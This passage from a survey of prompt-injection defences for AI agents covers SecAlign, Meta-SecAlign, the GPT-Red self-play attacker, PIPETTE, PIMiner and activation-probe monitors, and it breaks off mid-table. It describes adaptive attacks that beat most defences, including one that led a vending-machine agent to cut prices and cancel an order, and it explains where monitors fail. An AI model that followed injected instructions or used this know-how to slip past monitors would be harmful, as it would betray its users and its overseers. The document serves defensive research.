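SecAlign's attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo means little, because the model hardly did anything. Meta-SecAlign's large gain in completed tasks is also misleading, because the undefended Llama often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck repeating calls. The training removed these faults, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not determine. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered AgentDojo task completion by one or two percentage points, which is probably a better guide to its usual effect.

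The AgentDojo tests also repeated the user's request after each tool result, which is a separate defence. Without this reminder, attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time against the undefended model and 2.3% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, so the training accounts for most of the protection against these static attacks.

The researchers tested commercial models for comparison. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.2% of AgentDojo tests but 52.6% of SEP tests, where the attacker got six tries at each task. These figures don't isolate the effect of training, because a commercial service may include safeguards outside the model. But they suggest that a model can resist injections well in agent tasks and still follow them when it is only processing text.

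### The October 2025 test of twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and ten other defences. They used four families of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red teaming. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. For the human red teaming, they ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

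All the trained defences failed. A reinforcement-learning attack made StruQ print the target word in every case tested. On AgentDojo, the search attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, compared with 2% for the benchmark's static attacks. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, succeeded 100% of the time. Most of the successful reinforcement-learning attacks were disguised as text from the system, and the fixed training examples had evidently not prepared the models for this.

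The other defences did little better:

| Type | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO, an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |
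| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

The hidden checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key.

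Human attackers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. In a selected subset of the tests, people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore still fail against people.

Meta-SecAlign's 2% and 96% come from the same benchmark and differ only in the attack used, which again shows how misleading a low score against static attacks can be. But the results can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers generally tested each defence on the benchmarks from its original paper. PIGuard's 71%, for example, doesn't mean it would beat Meta-SecAlign on the same tasks.

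The test also measured only whether each defence could be broken, not how much work an attack takes. The researchers conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers, but the experiment does not show this for an attacker with few attempts, because they did not compare the effort needed with and without the training. Some of the attacks used information that an outsider might not have, such as a filter's confidence score after each attempt.

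### The defenders' reply and later tests

A later revision of Chen and colleagues' *Meta-SecAlign* acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection "is not solved". It cites two other studies with successful reinforcement-learning attacks, and an attack through images that succeeded against a version of Meta-SecAlign built on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

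The revision also includes tests with GCG, in which the attacker again tries to make the model print a particular word. Meta-SecAlign reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% on the undefended 70B model to 47.1%, and from 87.0% to 20.7% on an 8B model. The training therefore makes at least one kind of adaptive attack less successful. However, 53.8% of the attacks succeeded against the 70B model with SecAlign, far above the single-digit rates in SecAlign's original tests on smaller models.

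The researchers call the attacker in this test unrealistically strong because GCG needs access to the model's weights. That is fair for a commercial model whose weights are secret, but Meta released the weights of its 8B and 70B models, so anyone can use their own copy to prepare an attack on an agent built on them.

For protection against strong adaptive attacks, Chen and colleagues point to newer work, including OpenAI's GPT-Red.

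### Lost ability and ignored requests

In tests, Meta-SecAlign training reduced models' ordinary abilities only slightly. The 70B Llama model's largest drop across eight benchmarks was 2.7 percentage points on WASP, equal to one of that benchmark's 37 ordinary tasks. It lost 2 points or less on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Some other models lost slightly more on these tests. Llama 4 Scout, for example, lost 3.1 points on GPQA.

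The training also adds no delay when the agent runs. Training the 70B model took seven hours on eight high-end processors, which is little computing for a company that develops models. Developers who use the model can adjust the strength of the defence without retraining, by scaling the change that Meta-SecAlign made to the weights. A smaller change preserves slightly more of the model's ability but lets more attacks succeed.

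Average scores can hide excessive refusal, where the model rejects or ignores a legitimate request. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could block every injection by never following lower-ranked instructions, but it would then ignore many requests it should carry out. SecAlign's failure on AgentDojo was an extreme case, which a developer who had checked only its answers to short text tasks would have missed. Tests for excessive refusal therefore need complete agent tasks, with the user's request placed where it would appear in practice.

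Sometimes the user wants the agent to work on text that looks like a command without obeying it. Chen and colleagues placed 804 such sentences in the data and asked the model to rewrite each one more clearly. The undefended Llama model did this correctly 19.8% of the time and often carried out the command instead, while Meta-SecAlign did it correctly 78.9% of the time. The training made the model more useful on this task because it could edit a command without obeying it.

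The training doesn't help when the user wants the agent to follow some of the instructions it reads. Meta-SecAlign requires the harness to label each part of the input as trusted or untrusted, and it offers no protection if the agent has to decide which parts to follow. For example, a user might ask the agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email. The agent may ignore those tasks if the developer labels the email as untrusted. Labelling it as trusted lets the agent do them, but carries the same risk as endorsing a text in Prudentia (section 4).

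## Training against automated attackers

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were trained on injections prepared in advance, and both failed when Nasr and colleagues attacked them with new ones. A model trained on a fixed set of injections can lower its loss by learning whatever they have in common, as SecAlign's large Llama model did with their position. An attack built differently may still work, however long the training continues. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at AI companies, which collect attacks from human testers, prompted models and real incidents. These collections are small, so models soon overfit to their patterns.

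A trained attacker is a language model that writes injections and can keep supplying new examples. It improves through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The attacker does the inner search in the min-max formula from section 5. Search methods that start afresh on every task can need hundreds of agent runs per task. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical for building a training set of thousands of attacks. A trained attacker doesn't have to repeat the full search for each task, because what it learns on one task helps with the next.

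Google took an earlier step with its Gemini models, which it described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). He and colleagues cite that work as an example of a practice now common in industry, in which a developer runs an automated attacker against a model and then trains the model on the attacks it found. Wallace and colleagues place it among earlier projects that either prompted an existing model to write attacks or trained an attacker on narrow goals in few settings. Their own attacker, GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, trained on many more kinds of task and against defenders that were learning too. (Eric Wallace also led OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy.)

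### The self-play loop

In *self-play*, models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red is the attacker, and the defenders are agents built on several other models. A round against the invoice agent, for example, runs as follows.

1. *Choose a task and a defender.* The training program picks an ordinary agent task, such as paying this morning's invoice, together with the files and messages it needs. It also picks one of the defenders.
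2. *Choose what the attacker may change.* The program selects one piece of untrusted content, such as the body of the supplier's email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending private data to an outsider. The attacker can't change the user's request or privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions to a coding agent.
3. *Test and revise.* The attacker receives the user's latest message and the original email, and writes a draft. A tool inserts the draft into the task, runs the defender and returns what the defender did, often with the probabilities of its output. The attacker can revise and retest until it submits a final version or runs out of time. The program then discards these trial runs.
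4. *Check validity.* Code and language models check that the final attack follows the rules. For example, it may have to match the format of a real tool's output or stay under a length limit. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. *Run the defender.* The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. *Reward both.* The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the injection and completing the user's task.
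7. *Update both.* Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both models, and the next round begins.

Reinforcement learning exploits any loophole in the scoring. Without the validity check, GPT-Red could earn rewards by editing things that no outsider controls, and the defenders would then train against attacks that never happen.

The defender has to complete the user's task as well, so that it can't earn the reward by refusing to act. He and colleagues write a reward of this kind as

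*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*),

where *U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if not, and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if not. Paying the supplier and nobody else earns 1. Paying both the supplier and the attacker earns 0, and so does paying nobody.

OpenAI uses several defenders because an attacker trained against only one tends to keep using a single kind of attack that works (*mode collapse*). In one experiment, researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then tested the attacks that beat each defender on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to find weaknesses specific to each defender. Training the attacker while the defender stayed fixed also worked less well. The attacker improved mainly against that defender and did worse against models it had not trained against.

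The tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training data for agents and include browsing the web, reading Gmail and Google Calendar, calling developer-defined functions, and writing code. In some tasks, the attacker may supply only an image, such as an advertisement on a web page. Because it reuses ordinary tasks, OpenAI can train its agents against attacks on each new kind of work it trains them to do.

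The best evidence that self-play itself helps comes from a smaller controlled experiment on conflicts between high- and low-ranked instructions. The researchers trained a small GPT-5 model separately against three attackers: one that never learned, the same attacker with the testing tool, and one that trained alongside the model (self-play). The model trained by self-play became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a new approach and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, and text that imitated the defender's reasoning came later.

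OpenAI started GPT-Red's full-scale training run from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model, and OpenAI calls it the largest published training run devoted to safety.

### The human competition

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from the public competition described in section 1. In that three-week competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, 464 people attacked 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools such as shopping or healthcare services, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through screenshots.

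In each scenario, participants controlled one fixed piece of content and knew which action they had to provoke. They could read the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation wouldn't affect which ones participants attacked. For most models, they also switched off the extended reasoning that many products now use, so the success rates may not apply to those products.

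Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. More capable models were only slightly more robust. A few skilled participants strongly influenced the totals, so the averages are weak evidence of what an expert can do.

The organisers gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and shared the full set with the UK and US government institutes. The attacks help companies train their models, but a company can't use an attack as an unseen test once it has trained on it. The competition wasn't fully independent of the companies, since several helped pay for it and their employees co-wrote the study.

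### GPT-Red against people and products

OpenAI's researchers removed the human-written attacks from the competition's scenarios and had models write new attacks, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when given one try and no access to the target, and considerably better with the testing tool. GPT-Red did best, succeeding in far more scenarios than the human participants had.

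The comparison shows that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but GPT-Red and the humans did not compete on equal terms. The human average includes beginners, who could switch between models freely, while GPT-Red concentrated on one target and had a tool that can return output probabilities and feedback from judge models. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not.

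Two other tests used complete agents. In one, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios, carrying lessons from one to the next. They progressed at a similar pace on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In the other test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This test covered only one product, but it shows that practice on a simulation can be enough to attack a live system.

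### GPT-5.6

OpenAI then added attacks written by GPT-Red to GPT-5.6's training. It tested the model in several ways, and each test included something that was not in the training.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored GPT-Red attacks | The stronger half of the attacks, some sets of tasks, and all coding tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test set |
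| New attacks by GPT-Red | The competition's scenarios | Attack success below 4% |
| Attacks from the competition | Injections written by people | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | A collection from a specialised attacker | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The researchers measured how often each stored attack succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is harder than the usual random split because the model has to resist attacks stronger than any it trained on. But both halves come from the same attacker, so the test is weaker evidence of how the model would handle attacks from other sources. Some errors come from ambiguous tasks or faulty grading, so even a perfect model might score below 100%.

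The stored attacks did much better than the new ones partly because the researchers had selected them for success, whereas the 4% figure is an average over GPT-Red's attempts. At 4% per attempt, an attacker still has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 independent attempts, by the formula in section 1.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. It notes that the test with new attacks used no safeguards outside the model, so the attacks succeeded more often than a real attacker's would against the finished product.

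The tests also can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways, and OpenAI did not report results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. It also did not report how often the new model refuses or ignores legitimate requests, although the researchers say they set out to measure this. A robustness score is hard to interpret without that figure, as SecAlign's failure on AgentDojo showed.

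### Diversity of the training attacks

He et al. found that a higher success rate often doesn't make an attacker better for training. They tested this with two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

Both attackers learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. If the attacker writes a group of injections, each one's score is

(*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *μ* is the group's average and *σ* is its standard deviation. If two out of eight injections succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful texts more likely. An attacker that has found one trick can therefore keep earning high scores by repeating it on new tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith include measures to encourage variety, but these look at wording, so the attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the trick.

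The researchers' own attacker, part of a system called PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for using a new strategy. A language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system then reduces these descriptions to a small dictionary of basic strategies. For a new injection, another model rates how well the dictionary explains it, and the system converts the rating to a number *E* between 0 and 1. The extra reward is 1 − *E* if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack therefore earns nearly 1 if its strategy is unfamiliar and almost nothing if it only rewords an old one. The system rebuilds the dictionary at intervals and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't regain the extra reward by returning to an earlier strategy.

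He and colleagues ran all three attackers on 560 training tasks, trained small models on the attacks each one found, and tested the models against three other attacks on 40 AgentDojo tests. The table gives results for models trained by reinforcement learning. "Later attack success" is the success rate of whichever of the three test attacks did best.

| Attacker used for training | Qwen3-4B: training tasks beaten | Qwen3-4B: later attack success | Llama 8B: training tasks beaten | Llama 8B: later attack success |
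|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 27.5% | 25% | 25.0% |
| PISmith | 69% | 47.5% | 27% | 27.5% |
| PIPETTE | 71% | 20.0% | 41% | 10.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer's, but training against them produced a much weaker defender. The gap on Llama was one test out of 40, which is too small to mean much. Training against PIPETTE's attacks produced the best defenders on both models. Diversity is a plausible reason, but PIPETTE's attacker also found more attacks than the others, and the researchers do not claim that diversity alone explains the difference.

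PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. A single reward for a whole task doesn't show which of the agent's tokens caused a failure. During training, the developer knows where the injection is, so PIPETTE computes the probability of each token twice, once after a note to ignore the injection and once after a note to obey it. The token's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. Suppose the token that begins the supplier's account number has a probability of 0.8 after the note to ignore and 0.1 after the note to obey (invented figures). Its score is log 8, or about 2.1, and training makes it more likely. A token that leads to the attacker's account would get a negative score.

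The complete system did well against a search that makes up to 248 attempts on each AgentDojo test and learns from its failures:

| Model | Attack success without PIPETTE | With a rival training method | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow the instruction hierarchy, but that evidently didn't protect it from this search. SecOPD trains a model to respond to data containing an injection as a teacher model responds to the same data without it. When not under attack, models trained with PIPETTE completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as models without that training, within roughly three percentage points.

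These rates come from only 40 tests, so 2.5% is one successful attack. The search used a small model with 4 billion parameters to write attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker or more attempts might succeed more often. They also ran only one round of attack and defence, without training a new attacker against the finished models.

### Transfer to unseen models

A company that trains its model against one attacker needs to know how well the model resists others, including any that learned on different models. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attacker, called PIMiner. It keeps what it learns in a library of text files, without retraining its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.7. Each file describes an attack strategy, the models and tasks it suits, and cases where it failed. For a new target, one agent picks the three most relevant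 files, another writes and revises an injection up to ten times, and a third updates the library afterwards.

PIMiner built its library by attacking GPT-5, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then tested PIMiner on 21 scenarios from the human competition and 30 AgentDojo cases that it had not used before. The table shows the share of these in which at least one of its ten attempts succeeded.

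| Target | Used to build the library? | Competition scenarios | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 81.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The strategies clearly carried over to models from other companies. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted all but one case in each test and was also the most robust model in the human competition. It did well against two very different kinds of attacker, which suggests that a model's robustness can extend beyond the attacks its developer used. The samples are too small for finer comparisons.

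Building PIMiner's library was also cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that it cost about $20 in queries to the target models, plus a subscription to Claude Code. GPT-Red required the computing budget of a large AI company, but an ordinary criminal could probably afford something like PIMiner. The researchers did not train a defender on PIMiner's attacks, so their results don't show whether a library like this would help protect a model.

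In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to attack chatbots for one set of goals, and it also became better at attacks with goals it had not been trained on. They did not test it on agents.

### Whether the gains carry over

The hardest test for GPT-5.6 would be a new attacker trained against it. The version of GPT-Red that attacked GPT-5.6 had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, and its attacks were part of GPT-5.6's training. Earlier models give some reason for caution, because GPT-Red found working attacks on every production model released from GPT-5.2 until GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training them. Repeated rounds of training also failed to protect the Go program in section 5 from a new attacker.

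On the other hand, GPT-Red's success rate in the exercise based on the competition fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues expect this trend to continue, with each more robust model helping to train a stronger attacker, which then helps to train the next model. That is plausible as long as the developer's attacker stays stronger than everyone else's. The human attacks can't show whether it does, because people wrote them in 2025 for other models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6.

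The results on new domains are more encouraging. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the stored attacks in coding tasks, which OpenAI had left out of its attack training. PIPETTE's models, trained on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, kept attack success low on two benchmarks with different user tasks. Still, an agent that handles payments would need other protection in a domain where nearly half of the strongest attacks might succeed.

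Less is known about long tasks. GPT-Red can normally change one tool result or a few files, and OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns. In the human competition, the agent answered only one user message after reading the injection. A real invoice agent might read hundreds of emails in a week, several from the same attacker, and save notes from some of them in memory.

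Long tasks also make it harder to train an attacker, because if every attempt in a group fails, all the scores are equal and the attacker learns nothing. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, address this by measuring how far each attack moved the agent along a known sequence of harmful tool calls, so the attacker can still learn from a near miss. On AgentDojo's Slack application, their attacker succeeded in 77.1% of tests, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method they tried. They used the harmful sequences it found to build a monitor that checks the agent's tool calls, and did not retrain the agent's model.

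Independent tests of GPT-5.6 would be more informative than further tests by OpenAI. The academic studies described here didn't test it. He and colleagues trained and tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the newest OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues attacked was GPT-5.1. PIMiner's 61.9% success rate against GPT-5.1 isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6, because PIMiner's is the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, while OpenAI's is an average over attempts. A fair independent test would give people and newly trained attackers the same number of attempts on both models, and report how many ordinary tasks each model completed.

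## Detecting attacks from a model's internal activity

Training makes a model less likely to follow an injection, but even GPT-5.6 followed some of the injections GPT-Red wrote for it. A monitor is meant to catch such cases while the agent is running. One kind, a text filter, scans incoming emails or web pages for signs of an injection. The monitors in this section use the model's activations instead.

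### Activations

A language model processes its input in layers, often several dozen. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers, called *activations*, depend on the token and everything before it. After the invoice agent reads a tampered invoice, the activations at the end of its input can therefore reflect the user's request, the genuine invoice and the added instruction.

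Although nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers in a model's activations, some combinations of them vary with properties of the text, and a probe can learn which combination tends to occur with a prompt injection. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only a short calculation.

### How to build a linear probe

The simplest probe gives each activation a fixed weight and adds up the results. A developer builds one as follows.

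1. *Collect labelled runs.* The developer runs the agent on many tasks, with and without injections, and labels each point where the agent is about to respond. The label *y* is 1 if the agent has just read an injection and 0 if it hasn't.
2. *Record activations.* At each of these points, the developer saves the list of activations *h* from one layer.
3. *Fit the probe.* Training finds a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a single number *b*, the bias, that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels.
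4. *Score new text.* While the agent works, the probe computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), keeps the score between 0 and 1.
5. *Choose a threshold.* The monitor flags the text if the score is above it.

Two activations are enough to show the calculation. Let *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, and suppose the activations after a tampered invoice are *h* = (1.5, 0.5). Then

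*w*·*h* + *b* = 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5,

and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. If a genuine invoice gives *h* = (0.4, 0.9), the sum is −1.1 and the score is about 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the tampered invoice.

In step 3, the usual loss for one example is −log *p* if the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) if it is 0. The tampered invoice has a loss of 0.20. If the same activations had come from a harmless invoice, the loss would be 1.70, and training would change the weights to lower that score.

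A probe uses the model's internals but doesn't explain them. An analyst can't tell from a score of 0.82 which sentence in the invoice caused it or what the attacker wanted. The probe's weights don't help much, since there are thousands of them and each applies to a number with no obvious meaning. Section 9 covers methods intended to turn activations into something a person can read.

### Results on agent runs

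Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless emails score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a working monitor would raise (see section 8).

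Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, followed this method on AgentDojo with eight open models of 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They recorded the activations just before the agent began each response. They trained the probes on two of the four applications, two kinds of attack and two versions of the agent's standing instructions, then tested them on combinations in which the application, attack and instructions were all new. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98. Probes with random weights averaged between 0.46 and 0.59, so training clearly found a signal in the activations. The trained probes' scores are slightly optimistic because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test data. That layer ranged from the second of 32 in one model to much later ones in others.

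The probes needed little training data. With Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.91. A probe trained on AgentDojo in English scored 0.94 on a Chinese translation, compared with 0.98 in English.

The labels in this experiment record whether the agent has read an injection, regardless of what it does next. The probe therefore flags attacks that the agent would have ignored, but it can also flag an attack that the agent is about to obey. Dong and colleagues found that models often follow an injection even though their activations clearly distinguish it from harmless text. They also trained good probes on two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the distinction doesn't come from security training.

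### TaskTracker and Attention Tracker

The activations before a response reflect the whole conversation, much of which is unrelated to the attack. TaskTracker, a monitor from 2025, reduces this problem by comparing activations before and after the model reads outside text. For the invoice agent, it would record the activations after the user's request and after the invoice, then classify the difference. Kale and Vishwanath point out that this comparison keeps the conversation fixed. A long or unusual request affects both recordings, while a change of task caused by the invoice affects only the second.

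Attention Tracker, also from 2025, uses a different part of the computation, the model's *attention heads*. Each layer of a typical language model contains these heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. During an attack, the focus of some heads shifts from the original instruction to the injected one, and Attention Tracker detects that shift. In the invoice example, these heads would give less weight to "pay this morning's invoice" and more to the sentence with the attacker's account number.

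Another method is to have the model classify the user's message before the probe reads its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the message asking whether it was malicious or benign, and the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discarded the instruction and its activations, so the model's reply did not change. On attack datasets the probe hadn't been trained on, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points out of 100 on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model. Asking the model to label messages "A" or "B", with no meaning attached, worked about as well on Llama and Gemma. The researchers work for Zenity, a security vendor. They tested the method on chat messages rather than complete agent runs.

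### What a text filter lacks

A filter that reads only an invoice can't determine whether the user asked to pay the account in it. A probe can use activations that depend on both the request and the invoice, so it may be able to recognize when the same sentence is a legitimate instruction in one conversation and an attack in another. TaskTracker measures how the invoice changes the model's state, and Attention Tracker measures whether the model's attention is on the wrong instruction, neither of which can be measured from the text alone.

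Monitoring internal activity may have little advantage over reading the text in practice. Kale and Vishwanath compared their probe with a simple text filter that weighs the words in the latest tool output. The filter distinguished AgentDojo conversations containing an attack from the same conversations without one about as well as the probe, or better. The probe did better on attacks written as plain text, without the conspicuous formatting of the benchmark's usual template. Real attackers have reason to avoid such formatting, so this advantage may matter more than the overall comparison suggests.

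### Long inputs and changed conditions

The most detailed account of probes in a large product is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It describes probes trained to detect users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. Its error rates don't apply to injections because it concerns misuse by users, but injection probes could share one problem it found.

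The probes scored every token in a prompt, then combined these scores into one. Averaging is the simplest way to do this, but it fails on long prompts. As an invented example, suppose a harmful request of 20 tokens is hidden in 900,000 tokens of ordinary computer code, and each harmful token scores 10 while every other token scores −1. The average is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code.

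Taking the highest score solves this, but a few tokens among 900,000 harmless ones may score high by chance. One version of this method flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers therefore also tried averaging the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and taking the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a harmful sentence still scores high. The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

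| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks over several messages missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe, highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Sliding-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
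| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The probe with the sliding window almost solved the problem of length, despite training only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The probes still missed many attacks spread over several messages, even though their training data included such conversations. They also missed over a third of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

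These error rates also depend on where the researchers set the thresholds. They weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate, because nearly all real users are harmless. A company worried about a single large theft might give missed attacks more weight.

An injection in a long web page resembles the harmful request hidden in code, so a probe that averages over the page would probably miss it too. Dong and colleagues' probes avoid averaging by reading a single position at the end of the input. But their agent runs were limited to 32,000 tokens, so it's unclear whether the signal would still be there after a million tokens.

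### A cheap screen and a slower check

A *cascade* uses a probe to screen every tool result and a large model to check only the results the probe flags. The probe is too inaccurate to block everything it flags, and the large model is too slow and expensive to check every tool result.

Kale and Vishwanath assume that a language model takes about one second to check a tool result. At that rate, checking a million results would take 278 hours of computing. If the probe screens them first and flags 2%, the language model can check the flagged results in under six hours. However, attacks that the probe misses never reach the language model. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the language model catches 90% of those, the two together catch 85.5%.

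Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower one, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. It can do so because the two make different mistakes. For example, the sliding-window probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%.

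The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, and a cascade could be more accurate than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the margins of error were wide, and the researchers compared threshold settings on the test data, which may make the best ones look slightly better than they are. The savings are more certain than the gain in accuracy because they come from calling the expensive model less often.

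Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from 2026, likewise uses probes to defend against jailbreaks. Kale and Vishwanath cite it and Google's work as evidence that putting probes in front of larger classifiers cuts costs by more than a factor of ten. Like Google's system, Anthropic's mainly addresses users who want harmful help. A request for help with a cyberattack is suspicious because of its subject, whereas an injected payment instruction may differ from a legitimate one only in who wrote it. The same cascade of probes and classifiers can screen for both, but each needs its own training data and tests.

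A high score can also trigger a warning to the model instead of a second check. Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. In difficult AgentDojo tests, this lowered attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. This method needs no second model, but it leaves the decision to a model that has already read the attacker's text.

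### Anthropic's probes on tool results

Anthropic runs probes specifically against injections. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's safety tests, the probes inspect tool results before the model acts and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. They run in many of Anthropic's products, including in every session of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The card's description doesn't cover how the probes are built, but Kale and Vishwanath cite them as a deployed example of the kind they study.

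Anthropic tested the probes with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Coding, without probes | Coding, with probes | Computer use, without probes | Computer use, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
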